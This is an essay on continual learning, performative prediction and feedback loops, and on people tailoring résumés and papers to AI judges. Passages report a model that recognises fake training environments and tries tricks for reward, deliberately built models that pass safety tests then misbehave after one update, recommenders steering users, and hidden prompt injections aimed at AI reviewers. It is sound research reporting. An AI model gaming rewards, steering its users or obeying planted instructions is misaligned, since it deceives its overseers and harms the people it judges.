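More often, companies retrain a model periodically, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that the company trained with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with their code.

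General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also keep notes between conversations, without changing their weights. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better use of these notes will make this form of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Notes have a safety advantage, since an operator can delete a bad one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights.

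### Why safety evaluations expire

When a model's weights are fixed, evaluators test the same model that the public will use. If a company releases a version every five hours, an outside evaluation that takes two weeks could describe a model the company has since replaced 67 times. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies this loss of certification as the main drawback of continual learning, because test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one specific set of weights.

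Cursor's tests before each release can catch a sudden decline, but a gradual one is harder to detect. Suppose a company compares each version with the last and accepts a drop of up to 0.1 percentage points in the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests. After a week of five-hour updates, that rate could be more than 3 points lower even though every version passed. The Oxford initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it if it moves further.

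Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the feedback. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "nerdy" manner made a model mention goblins more often. A company would be unlikely to have a test for such a side effect.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even a complete test of one version's answers cannot guarantee the behaviour of the next. A much simpler example shows why. Two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights. The first has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 10 and 0.1, so they give the same answer to every input. Both then receive the same training step, meant to lower their answer to the input 1, which changes each weight in proportion to the other. With a step size of 0.1, the first model's weights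 become 0.9 and 0.9, and its answer falls from 1 to 0.81. The second model's weights become 9.99 and −0.9, and its answer falls from 1 to about −9.

Bakman and colleagues also trained language models that passed standard safety tests but misbehaved after one update on harmless data. They built in this weakness deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models have it. But they cite earlier studies in which training on harmless data weakened the safety of ordinary models.

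A model may also behave differently in a test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there to get a better reward.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system changes as it learns from simulated users over many sessions. Evaluators would pause the learning at intervals to test the system, then use the results to predict how the live system will change. This would require realistic simulated users, which Cursor found hard to create. Small differences in feedback might also produce very different models, so a system that stayed safe in every simulation could still become unsafe in use.

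### The case for continual learning

A fixed model becomes outdated as the world changes. A coding assistant trained in January has no training data on a software library released in March, and it may repeat a mistake that its user has corrected many times. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a system should keep learning if its environment is too complex to learn fully in advance and it still receives feedback on its results.

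Outside coding, Behdin and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that keeps learning from the results of matching drivers with passengers. The system enabled millions of extra rides and raised annual revenue by over $30 million. Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed systems are no safer, because such systems either get worse as conditions change or need people to intervene. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the learning system goes wrong.

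Periodic retraining also keeps a model reasonably current, and it gives outsiders a fixed version to test. Behdin and colleagues object that performance declines between updates and that people have to decide when and how the system changes. But the people deciding can also reject a bad version, as OpenAI could have done in April 2025 if it had listened to its testers.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to feedback that a developer can trust, and they include the acceptance rate of code suggestions. Lyft can verify that a ride was completed, but an accepted suggestion shows only that a programmer wanted it at that moment. The case for rapid learning is therefore stronger at Lyft than at Cursor, and stronger when programmers test their code than when they accept it unread.

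## Learning systems that change the data they learn from

Programmers' reactions to each version of Composer train the next one, so Composer helps produce its own training data. The standard theory of machine learning instead assumes that the data would be the same whichever model a developer released.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the data that people later judge it by. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions defeat themselves, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, sends thousands of drivers down it and fills it with traffic.

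Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for this effect. Suppose a candidate would win 54 per cent of the vote without a forecast, and a published forecast adds half a point to that share for every point it is above 50. A forecast of 54 per cent would produce a result of 56, but a forecast of 58 would produce exactly 58, so it would be correct even though it partly caused the result.

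### Retraining until the model stops changing

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce after a developer releases that model. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the penalty for the model's error on one data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own release brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

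Developers can rarely minimise this directly, because they see a model's data only after releasing it. They usually retrain instead. They release a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to those data and release that one:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(current))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model back. No available model would fit that data better, so the developer sees no reason to change it.

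Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. A loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, which gives it a single minimum. It is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the data or the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for such a loss, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, and retraining converges on the same stable model from any starting point.

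Retraining settles if the model affects people's data weakly enough. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that no faster rate holds in general. If the effect is stronger, retraining may never settle. In an extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, people produce a 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and a 1 whenever it predicts less. A model trained on zeros predicts 0, people respond with ones, the retrained model predicts 1, and the predictions alternate forever.

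Large neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, so the theorem does not directly cover language models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later version that places the conditions on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks better. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the model stops changing, and the final model can still be badly wrong.

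### Flattered estimates at a clinic

Suppose a clinic runs its appointments on an AI system, which also estimates how many hours of staff time it saves each week. The true figure, T, is 10. Before each round of retraining, staff see the system's current estimate, θ, and report a figure of their own:

report = (1 − a)T + a(θ + b)

Here a is deference, the weight that staff give to the system's estimate instead of their own experience, and b is flattery, the number of hours they add to that estimate to please whoever reads the report. The developer then sets the system's next estimate equal to the average report. These numbers are invented.

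Staff who defer without flattering (b = 0) slow correction but do not prevent it. Their own experience still supplies part of every report, so each round multiplies the error by a, where a < 1. At a = 0.9, the error halves in about 6.6 rounds.

With flattery, the estimate settles where the report equals θ, which is at:

θ = T + ab / (1 − a)

| Deference (a) | Flattery (b) | Estimate settles at | Rounds to halve the remaining distance |
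|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 hours | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 hours | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 28 hours | 6.6 |

In the last row, staff add only two hours, but the estimate ends up 18 hours too high because each round's flattery becomes part of the estimate that staff add to in the next round. An estimate that starts at the correct 10 hours rises to 11.8, then 13.4, then 14.9. After five rounds it would be 17.4, and at Composer's pace of one round every five hours it would pass 27 within a week.

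The final system looks exactly right when checked against the staff's reports. It estimates 28 hours, and staff report 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. If the developer replaced it with an honest system that estimated 10, staff would report 11.8, and the honest system would look wrong by 1.8 hours. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point give no reason to change the model.

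Performative risk does not help here because it measures error against the reports. The system that estimates 28 hours is stable and has the lowest possible performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under conditions similar to those above, stable models are close to the models with the lowest performative risk, but this is reassuring only if the data measure the truth reasonably well.

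Flattery can do more damage than an honest mistake. If staff honestly misjudged the saving by two hours, the error would settle at two hours at any level of deference below 1. If they instead flattered the system by adding two hours to its latest estimate each round, the error would settle at two hours at a = 0.5 and 18 hours at a = 0.9. At a = 1, staff would give no weight to their own experience, and the estimate would rise by two hours every round without limit.

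So feedback can get much worse as people rely more on a system, even if nobody flatters it more. But the formula does not show that reliance raises deference in practice. The pathology experts described earlier moved about halfway towards AI advice on average, which corresponds to a = 0.5. They had no evident reason to flatter. At that level of deference, their errors would fade quickly in a loop like this, provided their own judgements were right on average.

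Even a small independent check helps a great deal. If observers timed the clinic's work and supplied one figure in ten, and staff supplied the rest, the estimate at a = 0.9 and b = 2 would settle at about 18.5 hours instead of 28. If observers supplied one figure in five, it would settle at about 15.1 hours. Comparing the observers' figures with the staff's would also reveal the problem at once.

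### What successive versions reveal

Without outside evidence, a developer can still learn something from how the system changes. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies retraining in nearly the same form as the clinic example. He divides people's responses into a part that depends on the current model and a part that does not, which he calls the stable signal. On a video site, a model's predictions of how long people will watch affect which videos they see, but how long they watch also depends on the video's quality, which would be the stable signal.

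Hardt proved that retraining can recover the pattern of a weak stable signal even if the model's own influence is much stronger. In that case, ordinary retraining can make predictions grow out of control, so the developer adds a penalty for large predictions. The predictions may still be the wrong size, but the penalty preserves their proportions. Two videos with true values of 10 and 20 might receive predictions of 3.3 and 6.7, which still rank them correctly.

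This result is less reassuring if people flatter. At the clinic, 2.8 hours of each report do not depend on the current estimate; 1 hour comes from the true saving and 1.8 from flattery. Both parts are equally stable, so retraining recovers them together. Uniform flattery need not change a ranking. If two features really saved 10 and 20 hours and staff flattered both by the same amount, the estimates would settle at 28 and 38. If staff flattered only the first, the estimates would settle at 28 and 20, and the developer would invest in the wrong feature.

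Hardt also shows how to measure a model's influence from three successive versions. The clinic's first three estimates are 10, 11.8 and 13.42, so they rise by 1.8 and then by 1.62. The second rise is 0.9 times the first, and this ratio is the level of deference. The developer can already calculate that the estimate will settle at 28.

But the developer can't tell whether 28 is true. A clinic where the system really saved 28 hours, and where staff deferred just as much but never flattered, would produce the same sequence of estimates. The calculation also fails if people's deference changes between versions, as a developer would expect if users were becoming more dependent.

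Keeping old data does not solve the problem either. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that retraining on the average of the last two datasets can settle when the model's influence on the data is up to about 15 per cent beyond the usual limit, where retraining on the latest data alone would not. The stable points stay the same, so the clinic's estimate would still end at 28.

Random errors also build up in the loop. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that reaching a stable point does not show how uncertain the result is, because each round's uncertainty carries into the next. If sampling error in the clinic's reports typically moved a single round's estimate by 1 hour, the long-run estimate would typically vary by about 2.3 hours at a = 0.9. A margin of error calculated from only the latest reports would be less than half as wide as it should be.

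### Loops in language models

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* counts self-evolving language models among the systems with this kind of feedback. A feedback loop can also form without raters, because text that models write ends up in the training data of later models. Some researchers fear model collapse, in which successive models lose important parts of the original data, such as rare expressions or uncommon facts.

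Hardt's 2026 analysis helps to explain why repeated training on mixtures of real and model-generated data can remain stable. He worked out when the influence of the first model disappears. In a simple average, an error in the first model shrinks to about a thousandth of its size after ten rounds if half the data in each round are real and half come from the previous model, but it never fades if all the data come from the previous model. Hardt also found that keeping generated data from earlier rounds changes how quickly the process converges. Earlier work that he cites found that fresh or accumulated real data can prevent collapse.

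Real text serves the same purpose here as the observers' figures at the clinic, and it helps only while it remains independent of the model. If people who use a chatbot every day pick up its opinions, text they write themselves may carry some of its errors back into training. Hardt's analysis treats real data as a separate source, so it does not show how much this matters.

Fewer studies have examined training on people's approval as a feedback loop. Williams and colleagues' experiment used simulated users with fixed tastes, so it did not test whether a model can make its users easier to please in later rounds.

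### Learning and steering

A model's average error can fall because training fits the model better to people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or because the model moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. For example, a video site might learn that a viewer likes both cookery and chess, or it might show so much cookery that the viewer stops looking for anything else.

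An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with illustrative numbers, shows how a forecaster can reduce its error by steering the outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecaster predicts an even chance, and each percentage point above 50 in the forecast adds a quarter of a point. A forecast of about 76.7 per cent is stable, because the coin then lands heads 76.7 per cent of the time. But a forecast of 90 per cent has a lower average squared error (0.170 against 0.179). It exaggerates, since the coin lands heads only 80 per cent of the time, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. A developer who looked only for the lowest error would choose the less honest forecast.

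Stable models are also easier to recognise than models with the lowest performative risk. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can check stability by retraining once to see whether the model changes. To find the model with the lowest risk, the developer has to know how people would respond to every other model. A developer who only retrains on the latest data is not searching for models that change people, which may give some protection against steering.

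Predictions are sometimes meant to influence people. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If the help works, many of the predictions turn out wrong. A developer who judged the system by accuracy alone would mistake this success for a fault.

### Measuring influence over people

How much a company can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure. For each change that a company could make to its algorithm, take the average distance between people's data now and their data after the change. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages:

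P = max over changes f of the average over people u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's present data, such as the hours they spend watching a kind of video, and z_f(u) is what those data would be after change f. If P is close to zero, the company can do little better than learn from people as they are.

Hardt and colleagues examined what affects performative power in a model where people alter their own details to get a favourable decision. People put no more effort into this than the service is worth to them beyond their next best option. If a service is worth £100 and the alternative is worth £80, the company can induce at most £20 of effort. Outside options therefore reduce performative power, and a monopoly has the most, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, competition can remove it.

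That last result holds only if people can switch freely, and a clinic that would have to rebuild its appointments system to switch can't do so freely. By this reasoning, an AI developer has the most power over the people who depend most on its system. But the model concerns people who change their details to get a favorable decision, so it does not show that they would also give flattering ratings.

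Search engines provide the best measurements. Hardt and colleagues used figures from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from second place to first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing. Advertisements in second place averaged about 0.023 clicks per showing, so the move raised clicks by 21 per cent.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which 85 people used a browser extension for five months. The extension sometimes rearranged their search results at random, and the researchers recorded about 57,000 clicks. When it moved Google's first result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked on that result fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by 63 per cent. On searches that showed shopping boxes, the combined effect of a one-place drop, the boxes and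 advertisements was a 66 per cent reduction. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so they may not be typical, but the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain.

Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that all the orders they tried were therefore close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked results by their clicks would find evidence for almost any of these orders once it had adopted it. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because Google's own first choice received more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there. As at the clinic, people's responses reflected both what they had seen for themselves and what the system had shown them.

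Neither study measured an AI assistant, but Schroeder and colleagues made a similar measurement when they compared raters with and without GPT-4's suggestions. Companies could do this routinely by showing different answers to randomly chosen users and recording how much their later reports change. This would show how much the answers influence users, but not whether the influence is harmful. Hardt and colleagues stress that these are separate questions, since a company can also use its power to send people to better information.

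### When training rewards a change in the users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a company might steer people without meaning to. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For instance, a news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, leaving an audience that is easier to predict. ADS can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

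Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that exists from one that affects training. Suppose a recommender would score better next month if its moderate readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. That incentive stays hidden if training uses only the immediate success of each recommendation, because next month's gain does not count toward training. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the measure of success stays the same.

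They built two simple tests, which they call unit tests, to find out when this happens. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it makes this worse prediction now in exchange for an easier task later.

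The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The designers set the training method to count only the current reward, so a learner passes by defecting. Although cooperation usually sounds like good behaviour, here it means accepting less reward now to improve one's own future inputs.

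Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. This training adjusted each learner using only the current step, so a later benefit could not reinforce the move that caused it. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often failed the tests. Those that had changed their own inputs had easier tasks or higher rewards by the time of the comparison, so the procedure kept and copied them.

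This happened even when the method compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated just before, so it tends to start from a better position and score well. A similar correlation affected Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each move, even though no survivors were selected. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Setting a training method to ignore the future is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

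The researchers next simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

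The audience also changed under ordinary training, because the researchers had built that possibility into the simulation. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and smaller shifts when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders benefited from the incentive that population-based training revealed, though a simulation with a small network and invented readers is weak evidence about real news sites.

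Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which many learners train in separate copies of the same environment and move to a different copy after each step. A learner that improves its conditions then leaves the benefit to another learner, so selection no longer favours it. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training. However, with only ten learners and a comparison after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation, and the researchers concluded that developers would need other remedies.

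Companies make a similar selection when they run A/B tests. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot for three months and keeps the one with the higher ratings in the last week. One version may win because it has made its users more deferential or driven away the critical ones. The company can reduce this risk by also collecting ratings of both versions from people who have used neither, and by counting the users who left.

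## People who tailor what they submit to AI judges

People who want something from an AI system may deliberately alter what it receives, whereas readers who abandon a news site rarely mean to change its data. Job applicants, researchers with papers to publish and companies seeking customers may now have an AI system as their first reader. This gives them a reason to write for it, just as petitioners at a royal court had reason to word their requests to suit the king.

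### When it pays to change a feature

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and wants to judge them by their original details. A second player, Contestant, knows the rule and wants to be accepted, and will change their details only if doing so costs less than acceptance is worth. This is a case of performative prediction, because publishing the rule changes the data it applies to.

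Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which correlates with success at school. If a school selected pupils this way, parents could fill the attic with unread books. Suppose the school requires 100 books. If a place is worth £101 to every family and a book costs £2, a family will buy up to 50 books to get in, so every home that started with 50 or more will qualify.

The school can correct for this by requiring 150 books. Families who started with 100 will buy another 50, while those who started with 99 would have to spend £102 and won't bother. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the judge raises the threshold by the most that applicants can profitably add to their scores. The school then admits the families it wanted, but those with 100 books have to spend £100 to keep a place they already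 deserved. The correction fails if families' means differ, because a family with 120 books and only £20 to spare would lose its place.

Hardt and colleagues judge people by their details before any changes, but some changes make an applicant better. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) separates features that cause the desired outcome from features that only accompany it. Reading to a child might improve their schoolwork, but storing books in the attic would not. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who improve when that is easy and resort to cosmetic changes when it is hard.

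Such models usually assume that people know the rule exactly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that real people sometimes put effort into changing the wrong thing.

### Hidden text in research papers

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some now use AI to write their reviews. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers posted online contained instructions to AI systems in text that human readers could not see. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda University, Peking University and Columbia University, according to Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

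Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, had by 7 July found 18 papers containing hidden prompts for AI reviewers. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But the search could find only papers whose public version contained the hidden text, so the true number may be higher.

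One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin replies that such a trap need not favour the author.

These instructions may have achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of them and found no clear effect, because the AI review was very favourable without it. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions did not change the output when the user had asked for criticism. But Lin also cites research in which other hidden text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

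A researcher at KAIST, a South Korean university, withdrew a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the university promised guidelines on AI, according to the company blog CLOVA (2025). ICML called such hidden text scientific misconduct in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Although ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use AI, it compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. For 2026, ICML listed the practice among the abuses that bring "cascading desk rejections", meaning rejections without review.

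The conference also used hidden text to detect reviews written with AI. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out that would leave traces in such reviews. They flagged about 1 per cent of reviews as breaking a no-AI policy that the reviewers had accepted, and rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions.

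### Job applications and web pages

Job applicants were hiding text in their résumés years earlier. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden text in 2,030, about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of these hid professional content, such as lists of skills, rather than instructions to an AI.

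In the longer-running of their two collections, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall. The early cases predate widespread screening by language models, so those applicants were probably writing for older software that matched keywords. hireEZ has since built the researchers' detector into its systems. The researchers did not test whether hidden text helped anyone get a job, and they did not count applicants who tailored their visible text.

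Web publishers want AI answer systems to cite them, partly because those systems reduce visits from ordinary searches. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches, in which 1 per cent of people who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15 per cent of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. An industry now advises publishers on how to get cited.

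Some of the advice on getting cited by AI systems seems not to work. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, with 468,037 citations. When they compared pages within the same website, having a block of frequently asked questions made no significant difference. Pages with such a block did receive 18.1 per cent more citations across their main dataset, but that was because the blocks were more common on websites that the systems cited often for other reasons.

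Pages that closely matched the questions people ask received more citations, even among pages on the same website. Matching the question may be a real improvement, since a page that addresses it is also more useful to a reader.

### How much tailoring changes a judgement

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. When the candidates were equally experienced, adding one sentence that called a candidate exceptionally well qualified moved that résumé up an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 but 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. A direct instruction to rank the candidate above everyone else moved the résumé up 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. Among candidates of mixed experience, added text occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

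With DeepSeek, the gain almost disappeared once about 80 per cent of candidates used the added text. But even when the average gain is small, the few candidates who don't add the text can lose a lot. If nine of ten candidates add it and gain half a place each on average, the tenth falls 4.5 places, from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. Like the families with 100 books, honest candidates may have to copy the others to keep their position.

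Visible changes to research papers can also raise their scores from AI reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, without running new experiments. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Most changes were stylistic, though some added interpretations that the results did not support. The researchers also report that a detector classed 21 per cent of the conference's 75,800 reviews as AI-generated, so such gains could affect real decisions.

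Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, measured which changes in presentation affect AI reviewers' scores. They had two models write 4,080 new versions of 120 papers, with instructions to preserve the science, and had five models review them. The table shows the average change in score, on a ten-point scale, when a rewrite strengthened or weakened one aspect of the presentation.

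| Aspect of the paper | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the conclusions | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophistication of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Modest claims of novelty lowered scores more than bold claims raised them. Li and colleagues also told the reviewers to be strict and not to reward presentation for its own sake. This lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

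Caution can also raise an AI reviewer's score. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The models added qualifications, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often also withdrew claims. When another model deleted only the qualifications, the AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points. Two PhD students checked 60 of the qualifications and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information and 16 were warranted. Four other readers found GPT-6 Astra's revisions harder to read than versions it had only polished.

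These reviewers saw a single paragraph and had to judge whether its claims matched the evidence in it, while those in Li and colleagues' study saw whole papers. That may explain why the two groups rewarded different things. Some of GPT-6 Astra's changes were also real improvements. It made 20 changes to claims that the students had found overstated or contradicted, and both students thought all 20 were justified.

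It is hard to say whether newer models resist tailoring better, because the studies compare models that also differ in size and developer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 strengthened all six aspects of each paper at once. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 raised its scores by only 0.09 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.19, while the smaller GPT-5 mini raised its scores by 0.47. But after Opus reviewed and revised its own rewrites, the share of papers that GPT-5.5 rated 6 or higher was 21 percentage points above its starting level. Sonnet 5 was also one of the two reviewers that rewarded redundant qualifications in Liao and colleagues' study.

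An AI judge that responds to wording can still find real faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists considered GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers.

### A judge that anyone can test

A courtier had few chances to learn what pleased his king and much to lose from a wrong guess. An author, by contrast, can privately test draft after draft on an AI model, and a model with fixed weights retains nothing from the failed ones. Keeping the model's judging rule secret offers limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues note, outsiders can often infer the rule from the model's decisions.

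A trick that works on one AI judge can also work on many others. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers have different biases, which partly cancel out, while AI models trained on similar data tend to share the same ones. In their data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

Practicing on an AI reviewer may help less than one would expect. Li and colleagues found that rewriting a paper in response to an AI review gained no more on average than rewriting it a second time without one, and that further rounds added little. They did not test what happens when an author produces dozens of versions and submits the highest-scoring one.

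What an author learns can also go out of date. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website from one fortnight to the next. After two weeks, 40 per cent of the variation between pages was still the same, but after ten weeks only 14 per cent was.

### Whether tailored material reaches training

When an AI system overrates a padded résumé, the error affects only that decision unless someone later uses the résumé's text or the decision to change the system.

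Developers pretrain models on text such as public papers and web pages, and what a model learns there affects its later recommendations. Chen and Koudas found that 46 per cent of ChatGPT's mentions of brands had no supporting page, which suggests that the model was drawing on its training. In their controlled experiments, models ranked products with identical facts differently when only the brand names changed. A company could therefore benefit for years if its promotional pages shaped what a model learned. But the study did not trace what the models had learned to tailored pages, and famous brands also get plenty of ordinary coverage. The models had learned very little about the small software vendors in the second dataset.

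AI judges' scores could have a more direct effect if developers used them as rewards in training. A writing model trained on the scores in Liao and colleagues' study would learn to add qualifications that readers do not need. The researchers warn against using AI review scores this way without checking the qualifications against the evidence. They could not tell what in training had caused the GPT models' habit, so their results do not show that AI judges' scores are already shaping models in this way.

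In recruitment, the effect would depend on which outcome the employer used for training. Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply for a job, 200 pad their résumés, and padding doubles the chance that a screening model puts them on a shortlist of 100. About 33 of the 100 will have padded. A new model trained to predict who reaches the shortlist would rate padded résumés as twice as likely to succeed, repeating the old model's mistake. A model trained on later job performance would learn that padding makes no difference. The employer would see job performance only for people it hired, so it would also need to hire a few whom the screening model had ranked low.

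## Three ways flattery can change a learner

Suppose staff at the clinic keep telling its AI system that the new appointment schedule works well, although patients now wait an hour. This praise could change the system in three ways. Through the false-information route, it estimates that waits are short. Through the reinforcement route, it produces more schedules like this one because staff praised it. Through the self-image route, it starts to treat its own judgement as more reliable, so when a nurse later reports a queue, it changes the schedule less than it should.

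All three changes could happen at once, but a remedy for one may not help with the others. Self-image here means only the learner's estimate of its own ability or worth, and the effect of that estimate on its behaviour. A system could have such an estimate without feeling pride or anything else.

### What each route predicts

A learner can correct for exaggeration if the pattern is known. If staff always report waits 20 minutes shorter than they are, the system can add 20 minutes back. If it is known only that staff understate waits, the size of the correction has to be a guess, as Tan Zhenlin's was for the Chinese harvest. Automatic records of when patients arrive and when doctors see them would correct the estimate in either case.

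Knowing about the exaggeration does not protect a learner from reinforcement. In a simplified version of RLHF, training changes the odds of the model giving answer A rather than answer B by this rule:

new odds = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the clinic's system writes cheerful and candid progress reports equally often, cheerful ones earn one more point than candid ones, and β is 0.5. Training then raises the share of cheerful reports from 50 to about 88 per cent. The result is the same whether or not the praise was deserved, and whether or not the system could tell that it was insincere. The developer has to alter the reward to stop the change.

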